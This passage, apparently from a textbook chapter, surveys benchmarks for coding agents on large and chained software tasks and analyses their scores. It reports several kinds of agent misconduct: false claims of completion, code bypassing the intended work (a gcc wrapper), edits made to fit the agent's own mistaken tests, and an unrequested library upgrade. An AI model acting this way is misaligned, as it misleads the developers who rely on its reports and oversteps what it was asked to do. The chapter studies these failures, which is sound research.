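Mann's signing program and the Fluent UI table are two examples of an agent going wrong on a large task. To measure how often this happens, researchers need many large tasks and a way to tell whether each result works. Open-source projects supply both, because their releases come with notes on what changed and anyone can download the code and tests from before and after each release.

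### How a release becomes a task

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-EVO*, turned 48 releases of seven Python projects into tasks. One of them is the upgrade of DVC, a tool for managing data files, from version 0.33.1 to 0.34.0:

1. The researchers take the code as it stood at version 0.33.1.
2. The release notes for 0.34.0 become the request. They list eight changes, for example that `dvc remote add` no longer silently overwrites an existing entry. The researchers append the text of any issue or pull request (a proposed code change) that the notes link to.
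3. They run the new version's tests twice, once on the old code and once with the developers' own changes, called the *reference solution*. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a *fail-to-pass* test and checks new behaviour. A test that passes both times is a *pass-to-pass* test and checks that old behaviour survives.
4. The agent receives the request and the old code, without internet access. When it stops, the benchmark runs both groups of tests on its version.

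Le and colleagues discarded releases that had no fail-to-pass test or wouldn't install, then checked the remaining few hundred by hand. In the final set, the average request is about 2,400 words long, and the average reference solution changes 611 lines in 21 files. The average task has 874 tests, of which 81 are fail-to-pass.

### Full resolution and Fix Rate

An agent *resolves* a task only if every test in both groups passes. To give credit for partial work, Le and colleagues also calculate a *Fix Rate* for each task:

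$$\text{Fix Rate} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{fail-to-pass tests that now pass}}{\text{all fail-to-pass tests}} & \text{if all pass-to-pass tests still pass} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the shop's next release has 10 fail-to-pass tests for refunds and 200 pass-to-pass tests for everything else, and three agents attempt it:

| Attempt | New tests passed | Old tests passed | Fix Rate | Resolved |
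|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 200 of 200 | 80% | No |
| B | 10 of 10 | 199 of 200 | 0% | No |
| C | 10 of 10 | 200 of 200 | 100% | Yes |

The average Fix Rate is 60%, although only a third of the attempts resolved the task. Attempt B scores zero despite completing the refund feature, because it broke one old test. That score may be too harsh if the test checks the wording of an email, and about right if it checks that the shop charges each customer only once. Fix Rate is zero in both cases because it weights all tests equally.

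In SWE-EVO, partial credit adds fairly little. GPT-5.4 resolved 25% of the tasks and had a Fix Rate of about 34%. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b each resolved one of the 48 tasks (2.08%). GPT-4.1 had a Fix Rate of 4.65%, while gpt-oss-120b's was also 2.08%, so it earned no credit on any other task.

A low Fix Rate can mean that the agent left out new features or that it broke old ones. Le and colleagues report separate rates for tests of new and old features, and suggest that agents trade one off against the other. But they give these rates for only 11 of the 18 models, and for four of those, the two rates in OpenHands add up to exactly 100%. The trade-off is doubtful because separately measured rates would be unlikely to do this.

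### What the drop from 72.80% to 22.92% shows

GPT-5.2 resolved 72.80% of the single issues in SWE-bench Verified but only 22.92% (11) of the tasks in SWE-EVO. Task size probably explains much of this difference. Le and colleagues grouped tasks by how many combinations of model and harness had resolved them. Tasks in the hardest group had an average of 14.84 linked pull requests, compared with 1.67 in the easiest.

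The two percentages come from different setups. The first is from SWE-bench's public leaderboard, where the agent worked only through a command line. The second is from the SWE-agent harness, which was limited to 100 model calls per task.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness. The paper's abstract gives GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but its full results list higher scores for two Zhipu AI models in SWE-agent. GLM-4.7 resolved 19 tasks (39.58%) in SWE-agent but two in OpenHands, and GLM-5 resolved 18 in SWE-agent but four in OpenHands. No other model's results differed by more than four tasks between harnesses. Le and colleagues interpret the gaps as sensitivity to the harness but don't identify what in the harness caused them.

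The benchmark also has only 48 tasks, 26 of them from DVC. One task is worth about two percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of 25% runs from 14.9% to 38.8%.

GPT-5 mini labelled more than 60% of GPT-5's failures in SWE-agent as "instruction following", meaning that the agent misread, ignored or departed from the release notes. Nobody has compared these labels with human judgements, but if they are right, failing to follow the written request is a bigger problem for GPT-5 than faulty code.

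### Roadmaps and empty workspaces

*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 115 upgrades from 17 projects in five programming languages. Release notes can be too vague for a fair test, so the researchers rewrote them as *roadmaps*, which divide each upgrade into targets and state the required function names, default values and errors. The median task has five targets, and the median reference solution changes about 3,700 lines in 51 files.

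Each target has its own tests and a weight based on its complexity. If an agent completes targets with weights of 50 and 30 but misses one with a weight of 20, it gets a *Completion Score* of 0.8 and the task counts as unresolved. The formula has no separate penalty for breaking old behaviour, so this score isn't comparable with Fix Rate.

In May 2026, the best model was Opus 4.7 in OpenHands, which resolved 39.1% of the tasks with an average Completion Score of 0.692. It took about 140 turns per task. SWE-EVO's tasks are smaller, but its limit of 100 calls may still have stopped some agents early.

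Xu and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 classify 3,603 failed targets across 13 models. In 22.6%, required functionality was missing. In 6.8%, the parts were right but the agent had connected them incorrectly, for example by not passing on a parameter or not activating a feature. The second figure is a rough estimate of how often connection errors make an agent fail a test, and it excludes components the agent left unconnected if this didn't cause a test to fail. In a manual check of 50 classifications, experts agreed with 88% of the broad categories. The main source of disagreement was whether a failure was a connection error or another kind of code defect.

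The low scores are partly due to flaws in the tasks. While building the benchmark, Xu and colleagues repaired 45 tasks that had unclear instructions or faulty tests, and Opus 4.6's score rose from 19.1% to 30.4%.

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gives the agent an empty workspace and one requirements document, from which it must write a whole Python library. Xu and colleagues list 104 such tasks, with reference solutions of around 3,000 lines. With no existing code, the agent can't break old behaviour and doesn't have to fit its work into an architecture that others chose. Its score would therefore be weak evidence of whether it can add refunds to the shop's existing services.

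### From a design proposal to code

Large projects often discuss a major change in a written proposal before anyone implements it. Like the design documents that agents receive in ordinary work, the proposal explains what the change should do and how it should fit into the system, but leaves the implementer to decide much of where and how to write the code.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoLBench*, collected 100 tasks from proposals for 29 systems, including CPython, the standard implementation of Python, and Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. They applied these rules:

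- The system has at least 50,000 lines of source code.
- The proposal predates the code, and exactly one merged pull request implements it.
- The pull request changes at least 1,000 lines in at least 10 files, and source code makes up more than half of the changed lines.
- The pull request includes tests of the proposed behaviour.

They also matched each section of a proposal to the code that implements it and rejected candidates whose text and code didn't correspond well.

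The agent receives the proposal and the code from before the change, and can work for up to six hours without network access. The average proposal has about 5,000 words and the average system 2.4 million lines. The developers changed about 5,500 lines in 65 files on average, but the proposals name only 7.3% of the classes involved, so the agent has to find the rest.

In September 2026, Opus 5 had the best result, resolving 14% of the tasks in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. The median over 28 combinations of model and harness was 2%. In Claude Code, Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the fail-to-pass tests but passed all the tests for only 26.3% of the proposals' sections. It resolved 8 of the 25 Python tasks but only 6 of the other 75 (8%).

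Opus 5, running in Claude Code, also failed 27% of the pass-to-pass tests. Peng and colleagues pooled the tests from all tasks, so a few systems that no longer compiled could account for many of these failures.

The researchers then gave three agents more help. They added a file tree and a specification of the programming interface, both derived from the reference solution, which is the format that NL2Repo-Bench uses:

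| Agent | Proposal only | With file tree and interface |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to turn a design into a concrete plan. The failed attempts are consistent with this, since agents most often changed only some of the files that the developers had changed. This comparison treats the developers' list of files as correct, so it may count a workable alternative design as a mistake.

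Part of the gain could also come from the names of public functions. A test may call a function that the proposal describes but doesn't name, and an agent that chooses a different name will fail. Peng and colleagues describe checking for such names only in the tests they added. Even with the extra help, the best agent failed two thirds of the tasks, so writing the code is also hard.

### How well the tests check the proposal

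Peng and colleagues also examined whether a wrong implementation could pass. They changed one requirement of a proposal at a time and had language models alter the reference solution to match. Some of the resulting programs lacked a whole section, some had a wrong default or limit, and others called the old implementation instead of the new one. All passed the pass-to-pass tests.

The projects' own tests caught 1,031 of these 1,688 deliberately wrong solutions, or 61%. Peng and colleagues then had agents write more tests, and adding 754 of them raised the share caught to 96%. That figure overstates how good the new tests are, because the agents wrote most of them to catch these same solutions.

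The 61% figure matters for other benchmarks such as SWE-EVO, which uses the projects' tests as they are, so an agent could resolve a task there while violating part of the request. The figure doesn't measure how often this happens, since agents may make different mistakes from the artificial ones. LoLBench also leaves out tests of new behaviour that call private functions, and these might have caught more mistakes.

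### Project-scale tasks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has only 20 tasks, but each is the size of a whole project, such as rewriting Kubernetes in Rust or building a chat service like Slack. Human experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours per task, and agents get two to ten. In June 2026, none of the 13 combinations of model and harness resolved more than 30%, with five attempts at each task.

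Such a score can leave out a lot of working code. The Kubernetes task has about 3,600 tests, and an agent that fails even one of them fails the task.

Ordinary tests can also miss a fault that makes a product unusable. For some tasks, an agent therefore opens the finished program in a browser and tries to use it. One chat service passed its server tests, but users couldn't get past the registration window. The final score is the lower of the test and browser results, so this attempt failed.

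Some of the verifiers check how a program gets its results. One task is to write a C compiler in Rust that uses the existing compiler `gcc` only to assemble and link its output. Without a check, an agent could submit a wrapper that passes all the work to `gcc`. Desai and colleagues found that agents bypassed the intended work in 132 of 1,300 attempts (10.2%). The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.7. The verifiers rejected all 132 attempts, but an audit can't count bypasses that leave no trace.

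Long runs also let researchers study compaction, the summarizing of earlier context to free up space. In the Terminus 2 harness, none of the 71 scored attempts with a compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of those without one. Summaries may have dropped information the agents needed, but this result doesn't prove it, because agents also fill their context windows more often on hard tasks and when they are already stuck.

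### The scores side by side

| Benchmark | Tasks and size | Starting point | Requirement for success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-EVO, Le and colleagues | 48; mean 611 lines, 21 files | Existing release and release notes | All new and old tests pass | 39.6%, GLM-4.7 in SWE-agent, 2026 revision |
| RoadmapBench, Xu and colleagues | 115; median 3,700 lines, 51 files | Existing release and detailed roadmap | Every target's tests pass | 39.1%, Opus 4.7 in OpenHands, May 2026 |
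| SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues | 20; estimated 40–400 expert hours | Varies, often a new program | Tests, plus speed, integrity or browser checks on some tasks | Under 30% for all 13 combinations, June 2026 |
| LoLBench, Peng and colleagues | 100; mean 5,500 lines, 65 files | Large existing system and design proposal | All new and old tests pass | 14%, Opus 5 in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, September 2026 |

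The first three scores are out of date. RoadmapBench tested neither Opus 4.8, which was tested in SWE-Marathon, nor Opus 5, which was tested in LoLBench, so its 39.1% doesn't show what agents could do by the autumn of 2026. LoLBench is the most recent of the four, but it covers only six models, with one attempt per task.

The column of scores also doesn't rank the benchmarks by difficulty, because their requests differ in how much they specify. RoadmapBench's roadmaps specify the interface, as do LoLBench's extra specifications. Opus 5 resolved 34% of LoLBench's tasks with those specifications and 14% without them. The amount of detail in a request can therefore change a score more than a new model does.

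### Behaviour without architecture

An agent can pass the behavioural tests in any of these benchmarks with a code structure that nobody requested. This is deliberate in LoLBench, whose tests use only public interfaces so that an agent can organise its code differently from the developers. Tests that depended on the developers' private functions would reject good alternatives.

This fairness is a drawback when the structure is part of the request. Peng and colleagues cite a proposal to replace CPython's parser, the part that reads source code, with a different type. An agent could patch the old parser until it accepted the same programs, and a test that only ran those programs would pass. The deliberately wrong solutions don't cover this case, because each had to behave differently from the reference in some situation. So the 96% measures how well the tests catch departures from the proposed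 behaviour, but not from the proposed architecture.

Tests can check the parts of a library's structure that its users see. One roadmap in RoadmapBench describes moving several classes of the library Optuna into a new package and names the package's files, including private ones. A test can confirm that `JournalFileBackend` is available from `optuna.storages.journal`, but that test passes whether or not the class's code is in the private file `_file.py`. Xu and colleagues state that their tests don't assess code quality or maintainability.

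SWE-Marathon's limit on `gcc` shows that a benchmark can enforce a rule about how software is built as well as test its behaviour. A benchmark could enforce an architecture rule with a dependency check like the shop's list of allowed pairs.

### Calendar time and working time

The Optuna upgrade in RoadmapBench spans 164 days in the original project, while the agent has two hours. The 164 days are the time between two releases, so they don't measure how much work the upgrade took. They include waiting for reviews, work on other things and days when nobody worked on the project. Several people may also have worked in parallel.

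SWE-Marathon's 40 to 400 hours are a better basis because they refer to working time. But they are estimates from the people who wrote the tasks, and nobody timed people doing them.

The agents' working time was short in comparison. Opus 5 spent an average of 58 minutes on a LoLBench task in Claude Code. Each attempt is also a single assignment, so the agent never has to extend its code later, unlike in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where each request starts from the code the agent produced for the earlier ones. An agent could therefore score well on all four benchmarks and still leave code that it can't build on.

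## Benchmarks of many dependent requests, and early reports of completion

In a *chained benchmark*, an agent receives a series of requests and starts each one from the code it left after the previous one. In the shop's project, the agent likewise builds billing on the first day, then adds refunds to that code in the third week and perhaps discounts in the fifth. The release upgrades of Le and colleagues, by contrast, are single requests.

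*Multi-step SWE*, which three researchers at Klavis AI published in November 2026, has 69 tasks with 574 steps in total. Each task has between 5 and 15 steps. A step is a request with its own instruction, hidden tests and time limit of two to four hours, which gives the agent 10 to 60 hours for a whole task. The tasks fall into four families:

| Family | Tasks | What each step requires |
|---|---|---|
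| Optimization | 18 | Make the next group of functions in a library faster without changing their output |
| Migration | 13 | Move an old application to the next version of its framework without changing its behaviour |
| Feature implementation | 18 | Add the features of a later release |
| Version upgrade | 20 | Implement the next version of a language, protocol or other standard |

The agent starts with an empty workspace or a bare skeleton in 34 tasks, and with an open-source project in the other 35. An attempt solves a task only if it passes every step, and steps get no partial credit. An optimization step also fails if the agent's code isn't faster than the researchers' reference solution. Since grading runs code that the agent wrote, the hidden tests also have to prevent the agent from earning credit without doing the work.

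### From Lua 5.1 to Lua 5.5

One version-upgrade task asks for an interpreter, written in Java, for the programming language Lua. It has five steps, one for each version from 5.1 to 5.5:

1. The agent receives the Lua 5.1 manual, the official tests for that version and some sample programs. It writes the interpreter from nothing.
2. When the agent stops, the benchmark copies the workspace, rebuilds the interpreter from its source code and runs the hidden tests.
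3. The benchmark adds the material for Lua 5.2 to the workspace, and the agent has to turn its own 5.1 interpreter into a 5.2 interpreter.
4. The same happens for the remaining versions. The fourth instruction, for example, is to "make it implement Lua 5.4 instead of the release it implements now".

If the agent fails a step, the next step starts from the code as the agent left it. The agent may fix its earlier mistakes in later steps.

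A design can also pass every test in one step and cause trouble in a later one. Lua 5.1 has only one kind of number, so an agent could reasonably store all numbers as a Java `double`, a type that can hold fractions. Lua 5.3 separates integers from fractional numbers, and `print(10 / 2)` displays `5.0` where earlier versions display `5`. The interpreter now needs two types:

```java
// Lua 5.1 and 5.2: one type is enough
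class LuaNumber  { double value; }

// Lua 5.3 and later: two types with different rules
class LuaInteger { long value; }
class LuaFloat   { double value; }
```

This change is modest if the agent kept all its number handling in one place, but if it wrote `double` arithmetic into a hundred places, it has to find them all. The Lua 5.1 tests can't distinguish these designs, because both give the right output.

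### From steps passed to tasks solved

The researchers ran nine models four times on each task:

| Model and harness | Steps passed | Attempts that solved the task | Tasks solved in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, mini-swe-agent | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
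| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 35.8% | 6.5% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 24.4% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro, Claude Code | 22.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7, Grok Build | 13.9% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Version upgrades were the hardest family of tasks. Across all models, 2.9% of attempts at them succeeded, compared with 15.0% for optimization. Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 is too small to mean much, since the 95% confidence intervals for their solve rates overlap (11.6% to 25.7% for Opus 5.5 and 9.8% to 26.1% for Fable 5.1).

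A solve rate of 18.5% looks low next to 56.8% of steps passed, but it is far higher than it would be if each step were an independent draw. The median task has eight steps, and eight independent steps at 56.8% would give:

```
0.568^8 ≈ 0.011, or about 1%
```

Using the actual lengths of all 69 tasks raises this to about 2%, because short chains are easier to complete. Opus 5.5 solved the task in 51 of 276 attempts, so its passed steps must be concentrated in certain tasks and attempts.

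The last column also shows that successes were concentrated in certain tasks. If every attempt had the same 18.5% chance of success, four attempts would solve a task at least once 56% of the time. Opus 5.5 solved only 31.9% of tasks at least once in four attempts, because it tended to solve the same ones repeatedly.

The best example of passes being concentrated in a few attempts is a 14-step task in which agents implement successive versions of the machine that runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The nine models made 36 attempts in total. Only three attempts passed the thirteenth step, and those three also passed all the others. If the passes at each step had been distributed at random among the 36 attempts, the chance of a given attempt passing all 14 steps would have been about 1 in 30 million. Differences between models explain part of this concentration, but not all of it, since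 Opus 5.5 solved the task in two of its four attempts and failed in the other two.

### What a failed step does to the next one

Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Early errors may well cause later ones, but these percentages don't prove it, because a gap this large can arise even when no step affects the next.

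Suppose a benchmark has two tasks of equal length. An agent has a 90% chance of passing any step of the easy task and a 10% chance on the hard task, whatever happened before. Half of all steps pass. Of the passed steps, 90% belong to the easy task, so:

```
pass rate after a pass:     0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%
pass rate after a failure:  0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%
```

A failed step here shows only that the agent is probably working on the hard task. The real benchmark also mixes easy and hard tasks, and it includes models that pass from 13.9% to 56.8% of their steps.

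Another calculation suggests that such lasting differences, for example in task difficulty or model strength, affect the outcomes. If each step's outcome depended only on the previous step's, and agents passed about 40% of first steps and 70.2% of steps that followed a pass, about 5% of attempts would solve their task. The actual average over the nine models was higher, at 8.7%.

Most steps also test behaviour from earlier steps, so one bug that the agent never fixes can fail several steps in a row without making the new work harder. In the optimization tasks, however, 88.2% of the failed steps produced correct output but too slowly. The next step then started from working code, so broken code can't explain a failure in that step.

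To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run each step twice, once from the agent's own code and once from a reference solution to the earlier steps. For the fourth Lua step, the agent would start from its own Lua 5.3 interpreter and, separately, from a correct one. If it usually failed from both, the step would be too hard. If it failed only from its own code, that code would be the problem. *Multi-step SWE* has a reference solution for every step but leaves this comparison to future work.

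### Starting from reference code

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *EvoCode-Bench*, on 26 smaller tasks with 227 rounds. In one condition, the agent kept its own code and session from round to round, and a round counted as passed if any of four attempts passed it. In the other, the benchmark replaced all earlier work with reference code and gave the agent one attempt at the round.

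| Model | Own code, best of four attempts | Reference code, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% |

Twelve of the 13 models scored 22 to 40 points higher when working from reference code than from their own. The exception, MiMo-V2.5, scored 17.3% with its own code and 7.9% with reference code.

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to problems that build up in the agent's own code. But the conditions also differ in that an agent working from its own code is stopped at the first failed round, and every later round counts as failed although the agent never tried it.

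This rule alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a task has eight rounds and the agent has a 75% chance of passing each one, whichever code it starts from. It scores 75% when it starts from reference code. When it builds on its own code, a single attempt earns credit for only 34% of the rounds on average, because one failure forfeits the rest. Taking the best of four attempts raises the score to 70% if they fail independently, but leaves it at 34% if all four always fail at the same round. Opus 4.7's 54.0% lies between these, so its gap could come entirely from the scoring.

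The comparison shows that later rounds aren't much harder in themselves. Agents passed 52% to 57% of rounds at each position from the third to the eighth when they started from reference code. When they continued from their own code, the share fell from 46.7% in the first round to 21.3% in the fifth and 7.7% in the tenth. Shen and colleagues also found that 57.0% of the failures when agents continued from their own code were in rounds that the same model passed from reference code. That share is higher in later rounds, as it would be if the count includes rounds the agents never reached.

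EvoCode-Bench ends an attempt at the first failure, so agents never continue from code that has failed a test. The benchmark therefore can't show whether one failure leads to the next. At most, it can show that an agent's own working code is harder to extend than the reference code.

Some of its rounds change earlier requirements. For example, the shop drops its event bus in the fifth week. Agents passed 43.2% of the early rounds that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier requirement.

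*SWE-Milestone* (2026), another chained benchmark, tested 12 models on sequences of milestones from real projects. Its abstract reports scores above 80% on isolated tasks and 38.03% in continuous work, but doesn't identify the isolated tasks. Unless they are the same milestones started from correct code, the gap could come from differences between the tasks. *Multi-step SWE* also cites SWE-STEPS, which chains pull requests in Python projects, when it mentions the comparison it leaves for later.

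### Flawed code that looks finished

A cleaner experiment varies only the starting code. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues had one agent attempt a task and kept its code if the agent declared the task complete but the code failed hidden tests. A second agent then received the same request and the first agent's code, without being told about the earlier attempt. For comparison, the second agent also attempted the task from the original code.

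The researchers collected 198 such failed results from two benchmarks. On DeepSWE, which consists of feature requests for open-source projects, the success rates were:

| Model | From the original code | From a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

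Success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 points, even though the median failed attempt that agents inherited already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. On the other benchmark, Terminal-Bench, where agents work on a whole machine through the command line, success fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points.

The agents examined the inherited changes in every run but seldom questioned them. In failed runs on DeepSWE, they kept 86.4% to 98.6% of the lines the first agent had written. Depending on the model, 58.9% to 88.2% of these runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. The same models passed most of these tests when they began from the original code, so the tests were not too hard for them.

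Agents had particular trouble with files that the first agent had wrongly left unchanged. They changed these files in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs when starting from the original code, but in only 6.7% to 15.0% when starting from the failed attempt, even though they often opened the files. Li and colleagues call this *acceptance bias*, meaning that the agent judges what remains to be done from the existing work instead of the request.

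In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inherited an encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests. It looked through the changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and stopped without editing a file. Its final message was "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The same model had passed all 11 tests when it started from the original code.

This is good evidence that flawed code can cause an agent to fail, because the request and the tests stayed the same. It doesn't show how much of the 56-point gap in *Multi-step SWE* has this cause, because there the agent receives a new request and works from its own code instead of another model's. The agent may have even less reason to recheck the old work, which nobody has asked for again, or the new request may lead it to the faulty part.

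The shop's team could reduce the risk by testing each feature before the next request builds on it. For example, an agent might report that refunds are finished when its code handles only orders with a single payment. An agent that later adds discounts may extend that code without noticing the problem, leaving the team with two faulty features.

### How failed steps end

Agents in *Multi-step SWE* seldom failed because they ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the time limit, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro reached the limit more often, in 39% and 24% of their failed steps.

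To find out why agents stopped, the researchers had Opus 5.5 classify the final reports from 2,157 steps. It didn't know which model had written a report or whether the step had passed. For the failed steps, the shares were:

| Final report | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Work complete, no gap named | 52% |
| Specific failing checks or missing features named | 26% |
| Time limit given as the reason for stopping | 3% |
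| No final report | 19% |

When Opus 5.5 classified 209 of the steps again, it gave the same label in 94.5% of comparisons. The labels are therefore consistent, though not necessarily correct.

The 26% are honest reports of unfinished work, but the agents still had a median of 66 minutes left when they stopped. Most harnesses allow this because they end the session when the model ends its turn. A harness or script could instead send the agent back to work whenever the agent reports an unresolved problem.

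The 52% of failed steps that agents declared complete without naming a gap are harder to catch, because agents gave the same kind of report for 73% of the steps they passed. Steps with such a report failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps, so a developer learns very little from the report.

The report is worth more from some models than from others:

| Model | Steps that failed | Steps that failed despite a report of completion with no gap |
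|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

For the same model and step, passing sessions lasted about as long as failing ones (median ratio 1.05), so unused time doesn't mean that the agents would have succeeded if they had kept going. The successful agents must have used their time differently, and one difference was what they checked their work against.

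### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

An agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Suppose the shop refunds cancelled orders in full, including shipping, but the agent takes the refund to cover only the items:

```python
def refund_amount(order):
    return order.items_cents

def test_refund_amount():
    order = Order(items_cents=4500, shipping_cents=499)
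    assert refund_amount(order) == 4500     # should be 4999
```

The test passes, so the agent has apparent evidence for its misreading. Unlike a hardcoded value, this code would also pass a test with different inputs, as long as the agent based the expected results on the same misreading.

This happened in several *Multi-step SWE* attempts. While building a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments in a command for moving messages. The standard in its workspace gave the correct order, but the agent changed the code to match a test it had written.

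Tests from someone else can help only if they cover the mistake. In the CSS task, agents build a layout engine, which arranges the elements of a web page. Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests but calculated the wrong size for floats, which are elements that other content flows around. Two of the public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

Successful attempts at the same steps more often relied on expected results that came from a source other than the agent. In a task on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a successful Opus 5.5 agent built an independent conformance suite and fixed the bugs it exposed. A Gemini 4 Argon agent that failed the step had tested only whether its program worked with OpenSSL. In a migration task, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed the routing of two web requests. In a successful attempt, an agent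 made the same upgrade but compared its program with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the upgrade.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often a better check would have turned a failure into a pass. Sometimes the agent saw evidence of a problem and dismissed it. In one task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program output "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted this because the code from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

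Refunds that the shop's staff have already issued by hand would be a good independent check on the agent's function. If the function returns 4500 for an order on which the customer received 4999, either the function or the manual refund is wrong, and someone needs to investigate.

### Completion claims and the agent's own records

An agent that falsely reports completion may be mistaken, or may have had reason to know the report was untrue. The 52% in *Multi-step SWE* doesn't separate these cases, because the agents could not see the hidden tests they failed.

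*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard. In its 25 tasks, coding agents build, extend or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. The study compared each final report with the information available to the coding agent: its actions, the finished product and the feedback it had received during development. These records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones, or about 15% in total. All nine contradicted reports claimed completion, while every report that admitted partial failure was consistent with the records.

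The 15% and the 52% are compatible because they measure different things. *Multi-step SWE* looked only at failed steps and counted reports that hidden tests proved wrong, while Wang and colleagues looked at all final reports and counted those that the agent could have known were wrong. An agent can easily be wrong without any sign of it in its records. In 11 attempts to build a new agent, the resulting agents each scored at least 90 out of 100 on the cases their builder could try but averaged 9.9 on new cases, so a report based on the visible score would have been badly wrong, even if made in good faith.

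The audit covers 61 reports from five models, all in the Codex harness, so the rate may not hold elsewhere. AI agents first labelled the failures, and the researchers then reviewed the labels. Still, the result is consistent with *Building to the Test*, where an agent's closing message listed the features of a library the agent had never written.

A reviewer can catch such contradictions without hidden tests. If the agent reports that refunds work but its last test run shows a failure, the session log is enough to refute the report. The log doesn't help when the agent is sincerely mistaken, so the reviewer then needs an independent check.

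### Whether project records help

If agents forget unfinished work or overlook the effects of earlier changes, it might help to have them write these things down. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, built a system that does this on top of Claude Code. The agent maintains four records:

- the current problem and its working hypothesis
- a log of findings, edits, test results and decisions
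- notes on which callers, tests and documents a change may affect
- procedures that have repeatedly failed

The system condenses these records into a short brief and returns it to the agent as it works. It also reminds the agent to update the records after every few edits or test runs. Before the agent changes how other code calls a function, or deletes a source file, the system searches for places the change may affect. If the agent appears stuck, for instance because it keeps rereading a file, a separate model session searches the records for something the agent has overlooked.

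In the shop, an agent that changes the `order_cancelled` event might note that billing and shipping both use the event and that the agent has updated only billing. Later edits could push this note out of the brief, but it would remain in the records for the final review.

Zou and colleagues compared plain Claude Code with the full system, using Sonnet 5 in both cases:

| Benchmark and measure | Claude Code | With StateHarness |
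|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench, whole chains completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| RefactorBench, checks on related imports, calls and documentation passed | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Five long command-line tasks, mean score | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE, bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE, previously passing tests broken | 16 | 23 |

RefactorBench requires a series of structural changes to existing code, and ChainSWE requires fixes to several related bugs in one project. The largest gain on RefactorBench was in follow-up work, where records of affected files should help. Imports improved from 82.7% to 94.4% and documentation from 90.9% to 100%, while function calls stayed at 93.3%.

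The increase in completed chains may be a single chain, because the two percentages match 5 and 6 out of 17. On ChainSWE, the agent fixed more bugs but also broke more tests that had previously passed. For the shop, this could mean that refunds work but invoices stop working.

The results also don't show that the records caused the gains, because the full system adds reminders, code search, a second model session and an instruction to run relevant tests before finishing. In one ChainSWE example, both agents first made a change that was too broad. Plain Claude Code ran only the tests for the bug and stopped, although its change had broken ten other tests. The agent with StateHarness ran further tests, found a failure and narrowed its change. Zou and colleagues credit a record that those tests had passed earlier, but the system had also instructed the agent to rerun them, and an instruction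 file could do that without the records.

The extra work increased recorded token use by 42% and running time by 28% on ChainSWE, and the token count leaves out part of the second model's use. LongHorizon-Harness, which divides the work among a manager, executors and an auditor, took almost six times as long as StateHarness on ChainSWE. It fixed fewer bugs than plain Claude Code (32.5%) and broke 47 tests.

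An agent may record a problem without fixing it. On one command-line task, the agent noted that its compression program missed both targets and might need further adjustment, then stopped. On another, it noted that its tests covered 85.9% of the code's branches when the task required 90%, and kept working until they covered 98.6%.

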